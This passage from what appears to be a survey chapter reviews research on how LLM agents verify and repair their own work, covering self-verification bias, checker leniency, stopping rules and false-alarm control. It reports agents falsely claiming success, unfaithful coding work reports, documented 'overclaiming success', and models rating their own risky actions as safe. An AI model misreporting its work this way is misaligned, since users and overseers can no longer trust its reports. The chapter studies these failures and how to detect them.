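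The full procedure, which is close to what the STRIPS monitor did for the robot Shakey, turns one large judgement into many small ones that a model can usually get right. An agent on a booking site rarely has a complete list of rules, but it can still compare the date, the city, the number of nights and the price with the plan, one at a time, which is better than asking whether the booking looks right.

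### When the same model makes and checks the error

A careful procedure helps only if the model can see the fault when it looks in the right place. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality is or how many there are, and models often can't see their faults on this task. A model can easily check an equation's solution by putting the number back into the equation, but to check an answer about a scan, it has to read the scan again, which is the same work it did to get the answer.

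Six small open models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, without seeing the correct answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, the share of wrong answers the model accepted was larger than the share of correct answers it rejected.

These figures could just mean that the models approve of everything. To test whether the models were especially lenient towards their own errors, Jin and colleagues had each of the six judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. They then analyzed the 122,364 verdicts, controlling for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are to all the judges.

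All six models still favoured their own errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

Models might simply like their own style, whether or not an answer is right. Jin and colleagues tested this with an equal mix of correct and wrong answers and found that models favoured their own correct answers too. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. The difference was 26 points for Gemma 4, while two other models had a stronger preference for their correct answers.

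Repeated misreading of the image seems to be a large part of the problem. When a model answered a question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of the cases where it had been wrong. Hiding the first answer stops the model from agreeing with it, but doesn't help the model read the image better.

Extra evidence also has to be relevant to the question. In another experiment, models judged whether a marked region was left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of cases without help and in 57% when the prompt gave the region's exact position on the axis in question. Giving its true position on the other axis didn't help (44%).

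Jin and colleagues built a check called MirageCheck on this idea. The model answers the question a second time without seeing its first answer. If the two answers conflict, it writes a neutral question about the visible difference between them, such as which side a shadow is on. In a new conversation, the model answers only that question from the image. In a final conversation, it decides which of the two original answers the observation supports.

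MirageCheck reduced false acceptances from about 73% of wrong answers to 40%, but false alarms, calculated from the reported averages, rose from about 16% of correct answers to 38%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from rejecting more answers, both correct and wrong. The average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong answers rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

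The experiment covers single answers by small models, not agents. An agent can often gather evidence that doesn't depend on its earlier reading, for example by running a program or opening an airline's website. It is most at risk of the same failure when it checks its work only by rereading. If it read 10/03 as 3 October when it booked a flight, it will probably read it that way again.

A different model may catch errors that an agent misses in its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker in another model family. But even different models can make many of the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one in which the errors of nine leading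 models overlapped so much that the models were worth about two independent votes.

### Checking in the same conversation

Where the check takes place also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix software bugs and then rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. The models gave their ratings in the same response as the fix, in the next response, or in a new conversation in which the user presented the fix.

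They measured the ratings with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a check on finished work, this is the probability that a randomly chosen sound result gets a better rating than a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a judge that usually gives the flawed result the better rating scores below 0.5.

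The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when given in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next response and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose especially for wrong fixes, which made them harder to distinguish from correct ones. The drop is more informative than the 0.99, which depends on the selection of bugs and fixes. In the earlier study of overconfidence, GPT-5.2-Codex also reviewed solutions in a separate run, but it rated the correct solution above the incorrect one only 58% of the time.

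In a related test with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Telling the model that it had written a piece of code barely changed its ratings, so the bias didn't seem to come from knowing who had done the work. The code had to appear as the model's own earlier output to produce the bias.

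A developer can easily miss this bias. When models rated other models' fixes in the same conversational format, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A check that does well on a fixed set of examples may therefore do worse on the work it judges in use.

A plain ReAct agent is at a disadvantage in checking its results because it judges each one in the same prompt in which it chose the action. Moving the check to a new conversation is an easy improvement, but it won't remove errors that the model makes every time. The medical models still favoured their own mistakes even though they already worked in new conversations.

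### Claims of success after a failure

An agent that accepts a flawed final result will usually tell the user that the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* calls this false success and examines it in two settings, one of which is tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In a typical false success there, the agent says a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

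Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed, and 616 of these ended with a false claim of success. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims were false. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed runs in the airline setting and 47% in the shop setting, but only 3% in the telecoms setting. In the telecoms setting, the simulated customer could check the state of the system as well as the agent, which may have exposed false claims earlier. This is only a possible explanation, because the three settings also differ in other ways.

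GPT-5.2 ended 13% of its failures with a false claim, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79% of its failures. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The other setting is AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents claimed success in 75.8% of the runs they failed (1,425 of 1,879). That figure covers only agent designs that can report either success or failure, and it excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without a report. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

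The problem persists in newer models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety documents for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

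On tau2-bench, models that read an agent's transcript were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Five models acted as judges with five different prompts each, and none of the 25 combinations had an AUROC above 0.64. Many were close to guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents hadn't seen, didn't raise the best score.

Confident language swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the five rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Four of the five did somewhat better when they couldn't see the closing message. Among the better-scoring judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 0.58 to 0.64. Even 0.64 is a poor score, so the closing message can't be the whole explanation.

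A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of transcripts with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged runs were fine, and the classifier did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse.

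AppWorld agents don't write closing messages, so the judges saw only the list of calls to the apps. The best judge, GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.54. According to the paper, the judges did poorly because they took a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of completed work, even if the agent had only read data. When the judges were reminded that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.54, but the other two judges' scores fell.

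The AppWorld test can't measure how well judges recognise flawed work, because it included no successful runs. It compared 100 false successes with 100 failures that the agent reported honestly, so a perfect judge would rate all 200 as failures and could score 0.5. The results from tau2-bench, which included successful runs, are better evidence that judges fail at this task.

### How common leniency is

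Models used as judges tend to accept too much, but there are clear exceptions. The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed examine how to reward a model during training when the program or model that marks its answers makes mistakes. These markers aren't agents checking their own work, but they too can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

On one set of mathematics problems, a language model grading answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based program on the same set accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, mainly because they were in an unexpected format. Some language models are easily fooled when they grade answers. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of answers consisting only of a single symbol or a phrase that introduces reasoning, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

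Some verifiers make the opposite error and reject correct results. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialized model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In another study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software fixes were defective and rejected the official fix. GPT-4 also rejected nearly every correct graph colouring.

A checker can err by accepting flawed work or by rejecting sound work. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. An overall judgement that an answer looks right tends to let errors through, while a test that requires one exact form tends to reject sound work. A designer therefore has to measure both kinds of error before making a check stricter.

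Checkers can also catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. In one study, a checker without access to the correct answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. This fits the lower detection rates of the strongest command-line agents.

### Looking for reasons an action is wrong

If a judge tends to approve, asking it whether an action is right may just produce another approval. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that look for evidence against their actions instead. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount on the bill and the names on the invitation. Both are correct, but one guest cancelled by message, and neither check would reveal this.

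Their procedure, BlackSwan, interrupts the agent before any action that would change something, such as requesting a payment:

1. *Expect*: the model states what the action should achieve.
2. *Suspect*: it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and links each to a value or command in the action. One suspicion might be that someone on the guest list didn't come.
3. *Test*: the agent looks for evidence on every suspicion, in its transcript or through new actions that only read data.

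If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent withholds the action and writes a new one. If the new action would also change something, it goes through the same procedure. Suspicions that the agent can't settle in advance, such as a network failure during the payment, don't block the action. The model has to complete the list before it gathers new evidence, so it can't quietly drop a suspicion or replace it with one that is easier to dismiss.

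Oh and colleagues compared BlackSwan with ACCORD, a method that checks whether the conditions for an action hold and approves the action unless it finds a violation. They had to rebuild ACCORD from its published description. The table shows the percentage of 417 difficult AppWorld tasks that each agent completed:

| Model | ReAct, no added check | ACCORD | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 | 8.6 | 27.6 |
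| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4 | 63.5 | 84.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 |

BlackSwan raised every model's score, though the one that already did well gained only six points. ACCORD lowered two models' scores. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ACCORD, whose own paper reports 69.8% with Qwen3.5-27B. ACCORD also benefits more from worked examples in the prompt. With Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mode off, three examples raised ACCORD's score from about 55% to 69%, while BlackSwan's stayed within about three points. On three of the models, BlackSwan costs 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as a plain ReAct agent.

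These totals don't show whether the search for counter-evidence caused the gain, because the two methods differ in several ways. Oh and colleagues therefore changed two features of BlackSwan separately, again with Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mode off:

| What the check looks for | List fixed before testing | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

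Looking for faults made almost no difference when the model thought of them while testing, but it added 5.6 points when the model had to write them down first. A fixed list also improved the check for supporting conditions by 3.4 points. Designers should therefore expect little from just telling an agent to be critical. The agent needs to list specific doubts first and then resolve each one.

The two methods also have different requirements for approving an action. ACCORD rejected 8.4% of the actions it checked, while BlackSwan rejected 54.4%. BlackSwan's agents also looked up more new information. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the check read nothing from the app where the error occurred, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's failures.

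On the conference trip, a supportive check of the hotel booking might confirm that the hotel is in the right city, has a free room and fits the budget. A list of suspicions could include dates in the wrong week, a duplicate booking or a non-refundable rate. The agent can look up all three before it pays.

An agent can't resolve an ambiguous request by looking for faults in its own results. If "a hotel near the conference" could refer to two venues, the agent may raise the same doubt about every booking it proposes. Oh and colleagues suggest treating a recurring doubt as a reason to ask the user.

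### Actions the agent leaves out

A check on proposed actions can't inspect an action the agent never proposes. If the agent books a room for the right week but forgets to cancel the booking for the wrong week, every action it takes may be correct. In the AppWorld experiment, leaving out a required change was the most common error for every agent.

Coding agents make the same kind of error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in its collection overstated what the agent had achieved. The largest group, about a third of all the unfaithful claims, presented unfinished work as complete. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the contribution the user wanted to update hadn't changed. Another agent replaced a text box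 with a drop-down menu in one form and said all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still had text boxes.

The tests in the first case could all pass because none of them covered the delivery. To find an omission, the agent has to use the request to list everything that should now be true, then look for each item in the finished work. It can't produce that list by reviewing its own actions one by one.

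BlackSwan can do this at one point, because it also checks the action that declares the task finished. If the old room is still booked, for example, that is a reason not to declare the task finished. Agents with BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BlackSwan objected to the final action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD objected in 1.8% and 4.1%, so its objections at that point did not indicate failure. BlackSwan still raised no objection to the final action in about four in five failed tasks.

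## When another round of checking and repair does harm

Another round of checking may catch errors that earlier rounds missed, but it may also raise false alarms, and an agent that tries to repair correct work may break it. Whether another round helps depends partly on how likely the work is to be correct already.

### The expected gain from one more round

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a loop of checking and repair with four probabilities:

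| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ₀ | The chance that the check accepts a wrong result (a false acceptance) |
| ρ₁ | The chance that the check rejects a correct result (a false alarm) |
| α | The chance that a repair makes a wrong result correct |
| β | The chance that a repair makes a correct result wrong |

Let *b* be the probability that the current result is correct. A repair can help only if the result is wrong, which has probability 1 − *b*, and it can do harm only if the result is correct. One more repair therefore changes the probability of a correct result by

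gain = (1 − *b*)α − *b*β

The gain is zero when *b* equals

*b*\* = α / (α + β)

The agent should repair the result below this stopping point and leave it alone above it. Like Tewari's threshold between revising and replanning, this rule compares an expected benefit with an expected loss.

Suppose a repair fixes 30% of wrong itineraries and breaks 10% of correct ones. The stopping point is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If an itinerary is already 90% likely to be correct, the gain is

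0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06

Out of 100 such itineraries, another round would fix 3 and break 9. The agent is three times as likely to fix a wrong itinerary as to break a correct one, but there are nine times as many correct ones.

If the agent repairs every itinerary in every round, the share of correct ones moves towards 75%, whether it starts above or below that. Starting from 90%, it falls to 84%, then 80%, then 78%. Starting from 40%, it rises to 54%, then 62%, then 67%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derive the same limit. Wang and colleagues use it to decide which questions should get further rounds, by predicting how likely the model's first answer is to be correct.

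Checking and repair can lower accuracy even when it fixes a larger share of the wrong answers than it breaks of the right ones, because there may be many more right answers to break. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models check their own answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When a model rejected an answer, it looked for the first wrong step in its reasoning and started again from just before that step. This corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. At these rates, the process raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of first answers are correct. If 90 out of 100 were correct, it would fix about one answer and break three or four.

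The rates also change from round to round. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, repairs fixed 41.5% of wrong solutions in the first round but only 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. Samanta and colleagues found that models became much worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds. One likely reason is that accepted answers leave the loop, so the correct answers that remain are the ones the model misjudges. An agent that estimates α and β from first repairs may therefore continue checking and repairing for too long.

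Running the whole process several times and taking the most common answer can sometimes get around a low limit. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that correct answers to a problem agree, while wrong answers tend to differ. Even if each run ends with the correct answer only a third of the time, that answer can still get the most votes. Voting works for a mathematics problem with one solution, but it is harder to apply to itineraries because two good ones may have nothing in common.

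### Estimating whether the result is correct

An agent doesn't know *b*, so it has to estimate it. Wu and colleagues have the check vote several times on the same result and update the odds that the result is correct after each vote:

- An acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − ρ₁)/ρ₀.
- A rejection multiplies the odds by ρ₁/(1 − ρ₀).

Take a check that accepts 80% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones. Each acceptance doubles the odds, and each rejection divides them by three. If the result was 70% likely to be correct before the check, eight votes could change the estimate as follows:

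| Votes to accept | Probability that the result is correct | Response if *b*\* is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 32% | Repair |
| 5 of 8 | 73% | Repair, for a gain of 0.6 points |
| 6 of 8 | 94% | Stop |

This calculation treats the votes as independent of each other, given whether the result is correct. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so eight votes from the same model usually provide less evidence than the calculation implies. Running the same software test eight times normally adds no evidence beyond the first run, because the result is the same each time.

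The votes are useful only if the check accepts correct results more often than wrong ones. Wu and colleagues measure this difference as

J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

J is 0.4 in the example, but it was only 0.03 when Llama 3 8B checked its own solutions in one test, accepting 39.1% of the correct ones and 35.8% of the wrong ones. Even if all eight votes accept a solution, the odds that it is correct only double, whereas the previous check would multiply them by 256.

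The check's error rates don't appear in the formula for *b*\*. A better check helps the agent judge which side of the stopping point it is on, but it doesn't make the repairs safer. In another test, Wu and colleagues used a specialised checking model with a J of 0.805. Five repairs still reduced the share of correct solutions from 72.7% to 9.7%, because the agent had to make them whatever the check found.

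### A stress test with a corrupted problem

In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, checked its solutions and repaired them. To make repair risky, Wu and colleagues changed a number or a condition in the copy of the problem the model saw during repair. Checking and final grading both used the original problem. An agent that repairs a hotel booking from notes with the wrong date is in a similar position.

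In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the model correctly calculated a total of $75. Only four of its eight votes accepted this answer. The copy of the problem used for the repair had "every 17 minutes", so the model changed the answer to $40. Six votes accepted the wrong answer, even though the check used the original problem.

The table compares several ways of deciding when to stop:

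| Method | Final solutions correct | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| One forced repair | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five forced repairs | 11.6% | 5 |
| Repair until at least 85% of votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Repair until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stopping rule with estimated rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Stopping rule with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

The stopping rule avoided nearly all of the damage from forced repair, but there is no clear evidence that it was better than making no repairs, since its lead was 2.2 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8. It also did better with estimates of the rates α and β than with their true values, so at least some of its lead doesn't come from knowing the rates accurately. The rule needs up to 300 labelled examples of repairs to estimate these rates, while a simple majority vote came within about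 three points of it without any estimates.

In the first round, repair fixed 32.0% of wrong solutions and broke 78.6% of correct ones, which puts the stopping point at about 0.29. If these rates had stayed the same, the share of correct solutions would have settled near 29%. It fell to 11.6%, so the repairs must have become even less helpful in later rounds.

By contrast, when the model saw the correct problem throughout, five forced repairs raised the share of correct solutions on 200 problems from 74.0% to 87.5%. A first repair fixed 42.3% of wrong solutions and broke only 2.0% of correct ones, so the stopping point was about 0.95. The stopping rule reached 84.5%, three percentage points less than five forced repairs. A fixed number of rounds can therefore work well in one setting and do serious harm in another, even with the same model.

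### Keeping the best earlier result

The stopping rule failed badly when Llama 3 8B handled every step on a set of problems with the same kind of corruption. Without repair, 80.3% of its solutions were correct, but with repair under the stopping rule, only 22.3% were. Repairs broke correct solutions 93.8% of the time and fixed wrong ones 5.1% of the time, so the model should almost never have attempted a repair.

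The cause was a bad estimate of the check's error rates. Wu and colleagues estimate ρ₀ and ρ₁ without labels, by looking for two groups of results in the vote counts, one with many acceptances and one with few. Llama's check accepted correct and wrong solutions about equally often, so the vote counts didn't form two clear groups. Using 300 examples, the method estimated that the check rejected 7.7% of correct solutions, but the actual rate was 60.9%. The estimate from 120 examples had been closer, at 27%.

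A correct solution got about three of eight votes on average. Given three votes, the probability that a solution is correct is about 80% when calculated with the true error rates, but about 0.2% with the wrong estimate. An agent using the wrong estimate therefore goes ahead with a repair that will almost certainly do harm.

An error in the estimates matters only if it moves the agent to the wrong side of the stopping point. For Mistral 7B, the estimated rate of false acceptance was 66 points too low, but the stopping rule did almost as well as it would have with the true rates. In simulations, errors moved the agent to the wrong side 18.3% of the time when J was at most 0.15 and the expected gain or loss was at most 0.10, compared with 1.4% when J was above 0.4 or the expected gain or loss was above 0.30.

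When a check is weak, Wu and colleagues fall back on keeping the best earlier result. The agent can go on making repairs, but a new version replaces the saved one only if it gets at least five more of the eight votes. With Llama, this brought the share of correct final solutions back to 79.3%. Choosing whichever version got the most votes, without the five-vote margin, did 45 points worse.

The fallback is close to making no repairs at all. The agent can never replace a saved result that has four votes, because a rival would need nine. This caution has little downside when repairs are harmful, but it misses some good ones when they help. In the test without corruption, the fallback reached 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five forced repairs. Wu and colleagues also chose the margin by trying different values on the same seven settings they report results for, so it may do less well elsewhere.

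Coding agents can lose a good result in the same way. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's code after each edit with known correct fixes. It defines backtracking as the distance between the current code and the closest the run has come to a correct fix. Only researchers who already have the fix can measure this, but an agent can save a copy of its code whenever the tests pass and return to that copy if a later change makes them fail. An agent that has cancelled a hotel room can't restore the booking this way.

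### Why newer agents gain from further work

These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, whose command-line agents gained 25.4 points on average after their first complete solution. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Stress test | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024 | Ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
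| Evidence for the check | Repeated votes by the same model | Mainly program runs, tests and file inspections |
| Task description used for repairs | Corrupted | Correct |
| Decision to repair | Forced, or made by a stopping rule | Made by the agent |
| First solutions correct | 70% | 32% |

The command-line agents had much more to gain simply because only 32% of their first solutions were correct. If all their later work is counted as one repair, and that repair broke as many as 20% of the correct solutions, it must have fixed about 47% of the wrong ones to produce the average gain. The stopping point would then be 70% correct, well above that 32%.

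The actual damage was probably smaller. In the three models that Luo and colleagues trained on the models' own first solutions, work after the first solution changed it from correct to wrong in less than 2% of runs. About 23% of these models' first solutions were correct, so fewer than one in eleven of the correct ones became wrong.

The corrupted problem probably explains most of the harm in the stress test. When Qwen2.5-3B saw the correct problem, repeated repairs helped, even though the model was just as small and the check still relied on its own votes. Wu and colleagues also made the repairs more random in the stress test, which may have contributed to the harm. An agent should therefore be most wary of further repairs when its description of the task may be wrong, for example because of a faulty summary or outdated notes.

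Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured the damage directly in software repair. They saved an agent's code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version, which showed when the code first became correct and whether it stayed that way. The table covers the runs that produced a correct fix at some point:

| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Broke, then correct again | Ended wrong |
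|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, SWE-bench Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

The rate of lasting damage was low partly because agents mostly stopped changing the code, and a check that leads to no change can't break anything. In successful runs, 48–63% of the steps after the first correct fix were checks, such as running tests, and another 15–29% were file reads and searches. Only 2–6% were edits to the source code, except with Seed-OSS, where edits made up 19%.

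Another round of checking and repair still takes time and computation. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then worked for 10 more steps. Across the main tests, 35–60% of the steps in the median successful run came after the code was already correct. An agent can't skip all of these steps, because it needs some evidence that its fix works. The study measures what agents lose by continuing after a correct fix but not what they gain by continuing after a wrong one, so it can't show whether further work is worthwhile overall.

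### False alarms over many checks

False alarms add up over a long task, just as they do when a single result has to pass many tests. Suppose an agent checks its work 20 times and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The total chance of a false alarm is lower if false alarms tend to occur in the same runs. But if the checks are independent, an agent can keep that chance to 5% over the whole task only by allowing about 0.26% per check, which would make it miss many real errors. It also can't set this limit in advance if it doesn't know how many checks the task will need.

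If the agent makes a repair after every alarm, and repairing sound work breaks it 10% of the time, the agent will break a sound result in nearly 10% of such 20-check runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, however long it lasts. Their method doesn't replace the agent's check. It takes the scores that a checking model gives after each step and decides when they justify an alarm:

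1. Developers collect past runs with the checking model's scores and a label for whether each run succeeded.
2. With half of these runs, they train a simple statistical model for each step, which uses all the scores so far to estimate the chance that a run will fail.
3. They convert this estimate into an evidence ratio, which shows how much more likely the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
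4. In the other half, they record the highest ratio that each successful run ever reached. They then set the alarm threshold so that only a limited share of successful runs would cross it at any point.

The evidence ratio is

(chance of failure / chance of success) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail)

If 70% of runs normally succeed and the scores so far suggest an 80% chance of failure, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or about 9.3. The second factor corrects for how common success is, so the ratio reflects only the evidence from the scores.

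Step 4 makes repeated checking safe. A successful run causes a false alarm if its ratio crosses the threshold even once, so basing the threshold on each run's highest ratio accounts for all its checks. The method also raises the threshold slightly in case the sample of past runs was unrepresentative by chance.

Accurate probabilities aren't enough to control false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues imagine a checking model that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. An agent might stop every run with a chance below 1%, expecting to lose few successes. But only about 1% of all runs succeed, and about half of those are in the larger group, so the rule would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

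They tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, with three agents. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, they compared methods with the limit on false alarms set at 40%:

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checking model's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores with a threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
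| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The raw scores caught slightly more failures than E-valuator but exceeded the false-alarm limit. Setting a threshold for the scores from past runs kept false alarms well below the limit but missed most failures. E-valuator may have caught more failures than that method partly because it came closer to the limit. Across all six datasets, E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limits and caught at least as many failures as any other method that did.

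By stopping runs early, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. A user who cares mainly about correct answers may not accept an eight-point loss in accuracy for a 16% saving in tokens.

The method needs enough labelled successes to set its threshold. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the second half of the data, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm. The limit also holds only if new runs resemble past runs, so a new model or a new kind of task would require new data.

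The limit on false alarms applies to runs in which the agent works uninterrupted until an alarm stops it. If the agent repairs its work and continues after an alarm, the rest of the run may no longer resemble the runs used to set the threshold. To use the method in a repair loop, developers would need to collect runs that include such repairs. They would also still need to estimate α and β, because the limit doesn't show whether a repair is likely to help.
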